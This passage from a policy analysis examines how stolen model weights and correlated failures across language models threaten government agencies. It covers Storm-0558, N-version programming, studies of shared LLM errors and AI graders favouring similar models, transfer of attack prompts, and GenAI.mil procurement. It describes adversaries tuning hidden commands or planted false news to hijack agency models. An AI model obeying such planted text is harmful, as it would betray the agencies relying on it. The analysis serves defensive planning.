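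Here too, the attackers accessed only a tiny part of what they could reach. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558 entered mailboxes at 22 organizations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group weighed what it wanted to know against the chance of being noticed.

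Of these cases, this one most resembles the theft of a shared model. Even if the State Department had managed its own accounts perfectly, it would still have depended on how Microsoft protected a consumer key, which had weaker safeguards. An agency that uses a commercial model likewise depends on how the developer protects its other copies of the weights. Microsoft had intended to keep its consumer and enterprise systems separate, and the stolen key worked on the department's accounts only because of a software error. The model case is worse because, where a government edition runs the commercial weights, anyone who steals the commercial copy also has the government's model, without needing such an error.

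The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. This weakens one defense of monoculture, that a single large supplier can guard its product better than several small ones. Microsoft had ample money and many government customers to protect, yet it left an old key in use for years. A large AI developer may well guard its model weights better than a small one, but an agency can't assume so from the company's size.

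The Board also recommended updating FedRAMP to include a procedure for special reviews of authorized services after especially serious incidents. Such a review could be useful after a theft of model weights, when the service might still meet all the ordinary controls.

### What the State Department noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert for unusual access to its mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which went off several times on 16 June 2023. Similar alerts had been false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft that day. The alert relied on a detailed log that came only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department heard from Microsoft a week later and could not reconstruct what the intruders had done earlier, because Microsoft had not kept that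 log for customers who hadn't paid for it.

State's staff caught the intruders without knowing about the stolen key, because they knew how people and programs normally used their mail system and saw activity that didn't fit. An agency could monitor a language model the same way, by logging which files it opens and which tools it uses and investigating anything unusual. This would be harder than with email, because a hijacked assistant may do only what it does every day, such as opening a record and sending a message. But an agency that keeps no such log will be in Commerce's position after an attack.

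### Revoking a key and replacing a model

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, eight days after State's call. The Board also says that Microsoft worked out how the intruders were using the key only on 26 June, so the exact order of events is unclear. By 3 July Microsoft had also replaced other keys and repaired the flaw. Storm-0558 tried and failed to make new tokens, then turned to phishing (tricking people into giving up their access), which Microsoft took as a sign that the fix had worked. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the old key, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery, which helped the company trace the intruders' activity.

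Microsoft did all this without knowing how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, and in a September 2023 post it said the key had most likely leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Soon afterwards it realized it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, as the Board was finishing its work. At that point it still could not say how or when the theft had happened.

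A stolen signing key works only while servers accept it, and the servers' owner can make them reject it. A thief can use stolen model weights without anyone's approval, and nobody can recall them, so the developer or host can only change the models that agencies run.

If they know the malicious passage, they can add a filter within hours, but a filter does less than a software patch. A patch corrects the faulty code, so every attack that depended on the flaw fails. A filter blocks only that passage and others that resemble it. The weakness stays in the weights, and the thief can use the stolen copy to find wording that looks different. Further training may reduce the weakness, though the developer can check this only by testing. Moving the agency to another model is more thorough, and it can be quick if staff have already tested one. Otherwise the agency may have to wait months for a new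 base model.

Hosted models have one clear advantage over the software of 2003. Slammer spread among machines whose owners had gone half a year without installing a patch, but when a provider repairs a hosted model, every customer gets the repair at once. The Defense Department does not get this benefit from Claude Gov, which Anthropic can't access after delivery, and an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not get it either.

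The developer could reproduce an attack more easily than anyone else. After the Exchange Online intrusion, CISA tried to recreate what Storm-0558 had done but could not forge the tokens because it did not have the key. If someone copies a model's weights, the developer still has the original and can run a suspicious passage through it repeatedly. CISA or the affected agency would need the developer's help to do this.

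None of this can begin until somebody suspects a theft. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, and CISA judged that the group could not have read the mail without creating the log entries that exposed it. But someone who studies stolen weights on private machines creates no entries in anyone else's logs. The attack itself may look like an ordinary letter. Even an agency that realizes its model has obeyed the letter would have little reason to think the sender had a copy of the model, because people also find wording that works by trial and error on the public service.

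## Experiments on whether different models fail together

An agency that suspects an attack with a stolen model can switch to another developer's model, but this helps only if the same attack fails on the new model. A second model that checks the first one's work also helps only if the two seldom make the same mistake. Models from different developers have different weights, but they may still fail in the same cases. Researchers have tested since the 1980s whether separately made software fails independently, first with ordinary programs and more recently with language models. Most of the tests on language models count mistakes on ordinary questions, not how often a deliberate attack works.

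### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same requirements without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail together on about three inputs in a million, so the vote is over 300 times more reliable than a single program. But if a tenth of each program's failures fall on inputs where a given other program also fails, the vote can fail on up to 300 inputs in a million. At that upper limit, it is only about three times more reliable than a single program.

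*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in January 1986, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version from the same requirements, then ran every version through one million automated tests. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded-software engineers, quotes their conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", meaning that so many shared failures would occur less than 1% of the time if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the one problem their programmers had worked on.

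Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent the faults that caused these joint failures. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for all programmers, regardless of their employer or tools.

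A second version can still bring a considerable benefit on average, but nobody can calculate that benefit by multiplying the failure rates. Cost used to be the main obstacle, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying N-version programming again now that language models write code cheaply. However, if the same model writes all the versions, they may well be less independent than versions written by 27 people.

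### When a better shared algorithm gives worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without an attack or unusual event. In their basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewers or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

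Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's reviewers put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The results below follow from the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor.

| | Both use their own reviewers | Both use the algorithm |
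|---|---|---|
| Chance that neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Average total value of the two hires | 4.483 | 4.478 |

If the first firm underrates a candidate, a second firm using the same algorithm repeats the mistake, whereas a separate reviewer would judge the candidate afresh. Yet each firm does better on average by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop.

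The loss is tiny in this example and in some of the paper's own. In one of those, with three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without. In another, the loss is about 4%. If the algorithm is much better than the reviewers, sharing it is the right choice. Under another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and under certain conditions with 15 candidates, the second firm gains from using the same ranking as the first.

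In government, the result matters when offices choose from a common pool, such as two services that each pick one suspicious shipment to inspect. The theorem doesn't apply to a tax agency and a hospital that each summarize their own letters, because they don't compete for anything.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

A job applicant whom one company's software wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, unless the software elsewhere makes the same mistake. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this, which they call outcome homogenization. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to f_k, it is

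H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

The denominator is the share of cases in which all the systems would fail if they failed independently, so a value of 1 means joint failures are no more common than they would be by chance. If two independent systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, 1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by both. If the share is actually 4%, H is 4. The ratio also works for the three offices that each had a 2% yearly chance of exposure to a theft. When they share one model, the chance that all three are exposed is 0.02 instead of 0.02³, so H is 2,500. H can be that high only because each separate exposure is rare, so it is unwise to compare H between systems with very different failure rates.

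Bommasani and colleagues expected H to rise as systems shared more components, and sharing training data mostly had this effect. They trained sets of two or three models on credit and census records, giving the models in each set either the same people's records or separate records from the same source. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, but had nearly the same accuracy as models trained on separate records, so an agency that looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

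The results for shared base models were mixed. In a test with photographs, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models derived from a common base model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In a test with text, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks in three ways. The method that left all its weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on produced the most joint failures. The other two methods produced about the same number, although one changed every weight and the other changed less than 0.1% of them.

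RoBERTa is far smaller and older than the models governments now buy, so these numbers don't apply to them. But they suggest that the share of weights a developer has changed is a poor predictor of how differently a model will fail. Even if Anthropic published how much further training Claude Gov had received, the Defense Department could not determine from that alone how many of the commercial model's weaknesses remained.

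A developer might instead train several models from the same data and give each customer its own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes in theory when this would help. Some errors come from chance in the training process, and separate training runs can reduce the risk that all the models make them. Other errors come from gaps in the data, such as having no examples of a rare group. Every model may then misjudge members of that group, and only more data helps. The proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, and the study did not test language models. Commercial developers' data probably has some gaps in common, since they all train on large amounts of public text.

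### Wrong answers that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Random guessing among each question's three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, against 13% for random guessing.

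Buying from another company removes only part of this overlap. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was almost 7 points, and sharing an architecture added nearly 8 more. According to the regression, agreement also rises by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Governments mostly want the best models, and those also have the most mistakes in common.

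Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two good models agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they already match on 82%. The measure is

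κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, κ would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy. The researchers used only multiple-choice questions. Officials mostly ask for summaries and drafts, where two models can be wrong in many more ways.

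Newer models show the pattern too, though its size depends heavily on the baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Random guessing is too low a baseline for agreement, because nearly every model tends to choose certain wrong answers. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen, and counted only agreement beyond what those estimates predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167, and those with the least similar writing scored 0.086.

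Tieman and Markou measured similarity of writing by compressing the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended requests. A compression program needs less space to store two texts together if they contain similar patterns. An agency could use this method to compare a possible second model with the one it already has, without access to either model's weights. However, the link between similarity of writing and shared errors was fairly weak (a rank correlation of about −0.2 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning), and they did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

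All these numbers warrant caution. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models seem to agree "too much" can change drastically with the definition of chance agreement and the choice of models and questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a popular test that all 37 models got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, models that all find the right answer will appear to share an error.

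But the correction is less useful to a buyer than to a researcher. An agency that wants to know how often a second model will catch the first one's mistakes needs the uncorrected rate on its own kind of work. If both models misread a table because it is confusing, the wrong figure still goes through.

### What a second opinion is worth

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3% right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but voting doesn't reveal which one. Part of the loss probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, so the result doesn't show that a vote among three equally good models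 would fail too.

Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. The human range comes from earlier research on crowds, so the comparison is rough, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. Still, agreement among the three models is much weaker evidence for an intelligence analyst than agreement among three colleagues.

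Models can also fail together when one grades another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers were correct without showing them the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One model from the Chinese Qwen series accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an operator may be unable to tell such a shared failure from real confirmation, because every check comes back positive.

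Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put a number on how much diversification can help. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that simply responded to a gap between the price and the asset's true value. If the remaining parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

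(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In their data, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. The formula gives 0.0155 for two models and about 0.013 for four, so adding a second model brings half the improvement that any number of models could bring. This can help a department decide how many vendors it needs.

They also found that more capable models had more strongly correlated trades and that a shared developer made no significant difference. The second finding is weak because seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Kim and colleagues tested far more models and did find an effect of sharing a developer.

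### Whether an attack carries over

None of the rates above measures whether an attack transfers, meaning that text prepared on one model also works on another. Benchmark questions are fixed in advance, while an attacker searches for the rare input that makes a model misbehave. Two models could therefore share most of their mistakes on tax law and still respond differently to a passage tuned to one model's weights. They could also make quite different mistakes on ordinary work and both follow the same hidden command. An agency can't use a low rate of shared errors as evidence that its second model would withstand an attack prepared on the first.

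Researchers have known since at least 2023 that attack prompts found by searching on one model can also work on models from other developers, and that their success rate varies greatly between targets. A single percentage means little without knowing how similar the two models are, whether the target has filters, how many attempts the attacker makes and what counts as success. An attack that gets a model to answer a forbidden question may not get it to send out a file.

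Ross and colleagues ran a test close to an attack, although they did not tune the text to any particular model. They filled a simulated market with copies of one model at a time and gave every copy eight comments per round. The comments were either all neutral or all false, claiming that the displayed fair value of the asset was 25 to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. With neutral comments, all three models always traded in the right direction. With false comments, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 68% of the time, compared with 54% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models made up the whole market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline.

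The market experiment resembles the case of a military staff whose model reads foreign news planted by an adversary. The same false text misled models from two developers, and writing it would not have required stolen weights. A second vendor gives little protection against such an attack, because the text misleads through its claims rather than through a quirk of one model. A thief with a private copy of a model can search for text that exploits its quirks, and such text should work less well on another developer's model. If so, a second vendor helps most against the attacks that theft makes easier, but the market experiment did not test this conjecture.

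Attacks should transfer more often between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, but the RoBERTa results suggest that the amount of retraining is not a reliable way to estimate the transfer rate.

Even a low success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. Suppose the attacker has ten passages that work on the stolen model, and each has a 5% chance of working on the hospital's distilled variant. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With a hundred passages, it is over 99%. These figures would be lower if the passages tend to fail for the same reason. Each failed attempt also gives the hospital a chance to notice the attack, so the protection from using a different model depends partly on whether anyone reads the logs.

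All the experiments on language models described here used public leaderboards, commercial services or simulations. None tested a deployed government system with its own instructions, filters, documents and tools, any of which could raise or lower the rates of shared failure. An agency could measure shared mistakes by giving two models a few hundred past cases with known answers and counting how many of the first model's errors the second one catches. To measure attack transfer, it would need to run the kind of test suggested earlier for Claude Gov, once with the filters on and once with them off.

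## GenAI.mil and the choice between one vendor and several

Even if most attacks prepared on one model fail on another, buying from several vendors protects a government only if it spreads the models sensibly among its offices. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's chatbot platform for unclassified work, ran on one vendor's model for almost nine months and has offered three since 31 August 2026. Civilian agencies could get four models for a dollar or less each. In both cases, officials wanted choice and the ability to leave a vendor that failed them. Protecting against a stolen model is a different aim, and some of what they did to provide choice makes that protection weaker.

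### Almost nine months on Gemini alone

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the only model at first, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow, according to Vincent. ChatGPT and Grok were not added until 31 August, and Anthropic's dispute with the department kept Claude off the platform.

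Some accounts have Grok joining much earlier. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) calls Grok the second model on the platform, probably mistaking an announcement for a launch. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced Grok in January, but BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* later found no confirmation that staff could use it, and Vincent's sources treated both models as new at the end of August.

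The date matters because most of the platform's growth came before it. GenAI.mil had a million users after two months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports almost 1.7 million by early July. A year before, only about 80,000 people in the whole department had been using AI, according to its technology chief in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). By July the platform also supported more than 100,000 custom agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). An agent here is a model that someone has set up for a recurring job, with its own instructions and files and sometimes links to other systems.

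These totals are a poor measure of how much people relied on the platform. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the first 1.3 million users sent tens of millions of prompts in five months. That is an average of fewer than 77 prompts each, or at most about one every two days. (The same article reports hundreds of thousands of agents in May, more than the July figure seems to suggest, so the department may have changed what it counts.) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a more informative figure, from the department's top AI official, who said in September that over 2 million people had used GenAI.mil in one week. That is about two-thirds of everyone with access.

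Until the end of August, anyone who stole the weights behind the military edition of Gemini would have had the model that every user and agent on the platform depended on. The agents are the greater worry because a person who reads a strange summary may notice that something is wrong, but an agent that handles the same form every day may have nobody checking its work.

### Eight companies for the classified networks

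On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to bring commercial AI onto its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Edwards, writing three days later, adds Oracle, which issued its own statement on the day of the announcement and was probably a late addition.

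With eight companies, the department has widened its choice of hosts more than its choice of models. Oracle mainly provides cloud computing, which is also much of what Amazon and Microsoft provide. Nvidia and Reflection develop open-weight models. The leading closed models come from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok. These are the three developers on GenAI.mil.

The more similar the unclassified and classified versions of a model are, the more likely one theft would expose the users of both. In September, officials described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Tuning would make the versions less similar, but by an unknown amount. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said in the summer that he wanted to extend GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.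 If that meant using the same models at every level, the versions would become more similar again.

### Four chatbots for a dollar or less

Low prices gave civilian agencies a choice of models. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates OneGov agreements, which offer a product to all agencies on the same terms. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement offering ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency, and xAI offered Grok for $0.42. GSA described the xAI agreement as having its lowest price and longest term so far.

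Prices like these make sense only as introductory offers, and two of the four companies have since moved to charging for use. From October 2026, OpenAI takes half off its normal usage prices, with no platform fee or minimum order, under an agreement that lasts until the end of 2028. OpenAI also waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google has instead kept its $0.47 offer and extended it twice, most recently to 28 February 2027.

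The same models are also used outside the federal government. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT, and its new terms cover about 23 million, including employees of states, local governments and tribes. Anthropic says around 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude, though nobody has verified this, according to BusinessToday's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

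GSA also runs USAi, a service where federal staff can try models from several developers in one place. (It is unrelated to US AI, a Maryland company with its own OneGov agreement, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform*.) USAi was free when it opened in August 2025 and now charges a platform fee plus the cost of usage. In return, GSA handles the purchasing and testing, which it says saves each agency months of work (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*).

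An office that a thief means to target could use USAi to run last month's letters through a second model and see whether the results are good enough. GSA doesn't advertise this use. It calls USAi a "sandbox", and a model that did well there still isn't connected to the office's records or procedures.

### Whether cheap access binds an agency

Critics of the low prices think agencies will find it hard to leave. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports concern about dependence on promotional pricing, along with warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that usage charges are hard to predict. FedScoop reported that when the first offers came out, OpenAI said agencies would have to sign a paid agreement after a year or lose access. GSA credits the AI agreements with savings of about $1.4 billion for roughly 3.5 million employees,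 or $400 each. If GSA measured this against normal prices, it is also a rough estimate of how much more agencies would have to pay to keep the same services without the discounts.

A defense official quoted by BGR made a similar complaint about GenAI.mil, calling it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into", meaning that what staff build in one product stays there.

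The critics' case is weak for plain chat, since someone who asks Gemini to shorten a memo today can ask ChatGPT tomorrow, but it is much stronger for what people build around the chat. ChatGPT Mil has projects and custom GPTs, which are OpenAI's versions of saved setups, and GenAI.mil's users had made their 100,000 agents before ChatGPT was available to them. Staff can copy an agent's instructions into another product, but they would have to reconnect its files and links. They would also have to check its work again, because a different model will respond somewhat differently to the same instructions. The low price makes dependence more likely, since an office that pays almost nothing never has to justify the purchase or think about how it would leave.

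In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor. GSA cites the memorandum, among other policies, in support of the OpenAI agreement. OMB suggests contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, handing over know-how and making prices transparent. For a closed model, such terms can cover only what belongs to the agency, such as its files and instructions, because the developer won't hand over the weights.

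These rules address rising prices and vendors that withdraw, but they help less with theft. An agency may have the contractual right to leave a vendor and still have no second model that works with its records when it learns that someone has stolen the first.

The new usage pricing removes one of the usual excuses for not having a spare model, which is the cost. Under ordinary licences at $15 per user a month, giving 10,000 staff a second assistant that they hardly use would cost $1.8 million a year. With no platform fee and no minimum, an idle model costs nothing and the agency pays only for the tests. Usage pricing may well make the main model's bill harder to predict, though, as the analysts warn.

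### Four models with a 5% risk each

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose four models are available and each has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in any year. An agency is exposed if an attack prepared on a stolen model would work on a model the agency uses.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one relevant theft | Share of agencies exposed by one theft | Average share exposed in a year |
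|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies use the same model | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Each agency uses one of four, split equally | 18.5% | 25% | 5% |
| The same, with attacks transferring to 30% of the other agencies | 18.5% | 47.5% | 9.2% |
| Every agency uses all four | 18.5% | 100% | 18.5% |

With one model, there is a 5% chance that all agencies are exposed. With agencies split equally among four models, the chance that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Each theft exposes only a quarter of the agencies, so the average share exposed is still 5%. But the split protects the government from the worst years. The chance that at least half of the agencies are exposed falls from 5% to 1.4%, and the chance that all of them are exposed, which would require the theft of all four models, falls to one in 160,000.

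Transfer reduces this gain quickly. If an attack also works on 30% of the agencies that use other models, one theft exposes 47.5% of all agencies (25% + 0.3 × 75%). Each agency now has a 5% risk from its own model and a 1.5% risk from each of the other three, for a combined risk of 9.2% (1 − 0.95 × 0.985³). That is almost twice the average exposure with a single model. Splitting never lowers the average in this example. It replaces a rare total exposure with more frequent partial ones, and the average rises as more attacks transfer. Real transfer rates vary widely with the models and the attack, so the 30% is only a placeholder.

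If every agency uses all four models, the theft of any one reaches every agency, and the government would have been safer with one model, assuming a single hijacked model can do damage alone. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a LessWrong post, argues for buying a portfolio of models and basing critical decisions on the answers of several. If a refund needs two models to agree and attacks don't transfer between models, a thief must steal two, which has a 1.4% chance of happening in a given year. This rule is practical for refunds, but it is hard to see how it would work for someone drafting a letter, who picks one assistant and uses its answer.

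Unlike a second model in daily use, a tested but idle spare doesn't expose an agency if it is stolen, so the agency's risk stays at 5%. Suppose that after someone discovers a theft of the main model, the agency needs two days to switch models with a tested spare and 60 days without one. Its expected exposure after discovery is then 0.1 days a year (5% × 2) instead of 3 days (5% × 60). This is a larger improvement than any in the table, and it is available even if all agencies share the same main model. However, with 30% transfer, the attack would still work on three in ten agencies after they switch, and a spare doesn't help until someone notices the theft, which could take years.

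No official decides which agency should use which model. OneGov offers the same products to everyone, and GenAI.mil gives each user three models so that staff can choose the one best suited to the task. An officer who uses only Gemini is exposed only if someone steals Gemini. But a headquarters of 500 people will probably have users of all three, and someone who plants a false news report needs only one of them to load it into the stolen model. GenAI.mil is therefore closer to the last row of the table than to the second. If each of the three models has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 14.3%.

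Protecting each buyer from lock-in generally makes offices more alike, because each ends up using a similar mix of several vendors' models. The department could get some of the benefit of splitting offices among vendors by giving different functions different default models and leaving the others switched off until needed. Staff would lose the free choice that the platform was built to give them, and I suspect few commanders would think that a good trade for ordinary office work.

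### Several vendors in one cloud

The arithmetic also assumes that the thefts are independent, which is doubtful for government editions because competing models often run in the same cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers at least six model families in GovCloud, its isolated region for sensitive unclassified work: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, xAI's Grok, Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron and Amazon's own Nova. An agency's software reaches all of them through the same interface.

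If there is a 1% chance each year that an intruder steals all the weights in a cloud hosting the example's four models, the chance that all the agencies are exposed in the same year is at least 1% instead of one in 160,000, or about 1,600 times as high. Buying from more vendors in that cloud does not reduce this 1% risk.

Amazon promises that neither its own operators nor a developer's can access the weights while a model is answering. This is a serious protection against a dishonest technician, but it only covers the weights in use. A cloud company also has to receive the weights, store them and load them onto its servers, and an intruder would look for the weakest of these steps.

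Sharing a cloud also has advantages, including after a theft. Amazon advertises that an agency can switch models with no new procurement, and that the agency's software inherits the cloud's security compliance. The cloud also has a common filtering service, so an agency could block a known malicious passage for several models in one place. Amazon sells these services and describes them favorably. Redirecting a program's requests to a new model takes a minute, but checking that the model does the job may take weeks. Still, the most affordable backup for an agency is another model in the cloud it already uses. That backup prepares the agency well for a theft from a developer's own network but poorly for a theft from the cloud.

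It is unclear whether the three models on GenAI.mil share a data centre, but they do share the portal. An intruder who took over the portal could, without stealing anything, alter what users send to any of the models.

Prue also considers the chips a shared component, since Nvidia makes most of those that run advanced models. A flaw in their built-in software could affect systems from several vendors together. The post recommends something like the department's old second-source policy, which from the 1960s to the 1980s required that at least two plants be able to make each critical electronic component. The comparison is limited because a second plant protects the buyer from a fire or a bankruptcy, but not from a design flaw, which both plants would reproduce. The AI equivalent, running one model in two clouds, keeps the service going when one cloud is down but gives thieves another place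 to steal the same weights.

### What another vendor costs

Each additional vendor means more copies of model weights to guard. The 5% risk per model is about what results from five hosting sites that each have a 1% yearly chance of theft. Four models at five sites each make 20 copies, with an 18% yearly chance that someone steals at least one. With two sites per model, there would be eight copies and the chance would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. A government that wants several vendors could avoid much of the added risk by limiting where each vendor keeps its weights, but it would have to give up some of the regions and resellers that make the products easy to buy.

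Staff time is the largest expense missing from the contract. Each new assistant has its own menus, limits and typical errors, and one hour of training for each of GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users comes to about 1,000 working years. Rebuilding 100,000 agents on a second model at two hours each would take another 100 working years, and most are surely not worth rebuilding. The department would do better to identify the few hundred whose failure would stop something important and practice running those on another model.

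Vetting takes the longest. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in June that the company expected it to arrive early the next month. Users got it on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* describes months of security testing before the release. Grok took at least as long. Negotiations and technical work may account for part of the delay. By contrast, once OpenAI's civilian service was authorized, GPT-5.6 reached federal customers a day after the public. An agency that hears of a theft can therefore switch quickly to a model from an approved vendor, but may wait more than half a year for one from a vendor it hasn't approved.

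## The removal of Claude from the Defense Department

In 2026 the Defense Department replaced Anthropic's Claude, which parts of the military already relied on. Removing it from the department's systems took between six and eight months. The cause was a contract dispute over what the military could use Claude for, not theft of the model. But the removal is the closest thing so far to a real test of how fast a government can replace a model.

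### From a contract term to a ban

The military began using Claude in 2024 for what appeals judges called "various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million over two years.

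That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and strikes it by itself.

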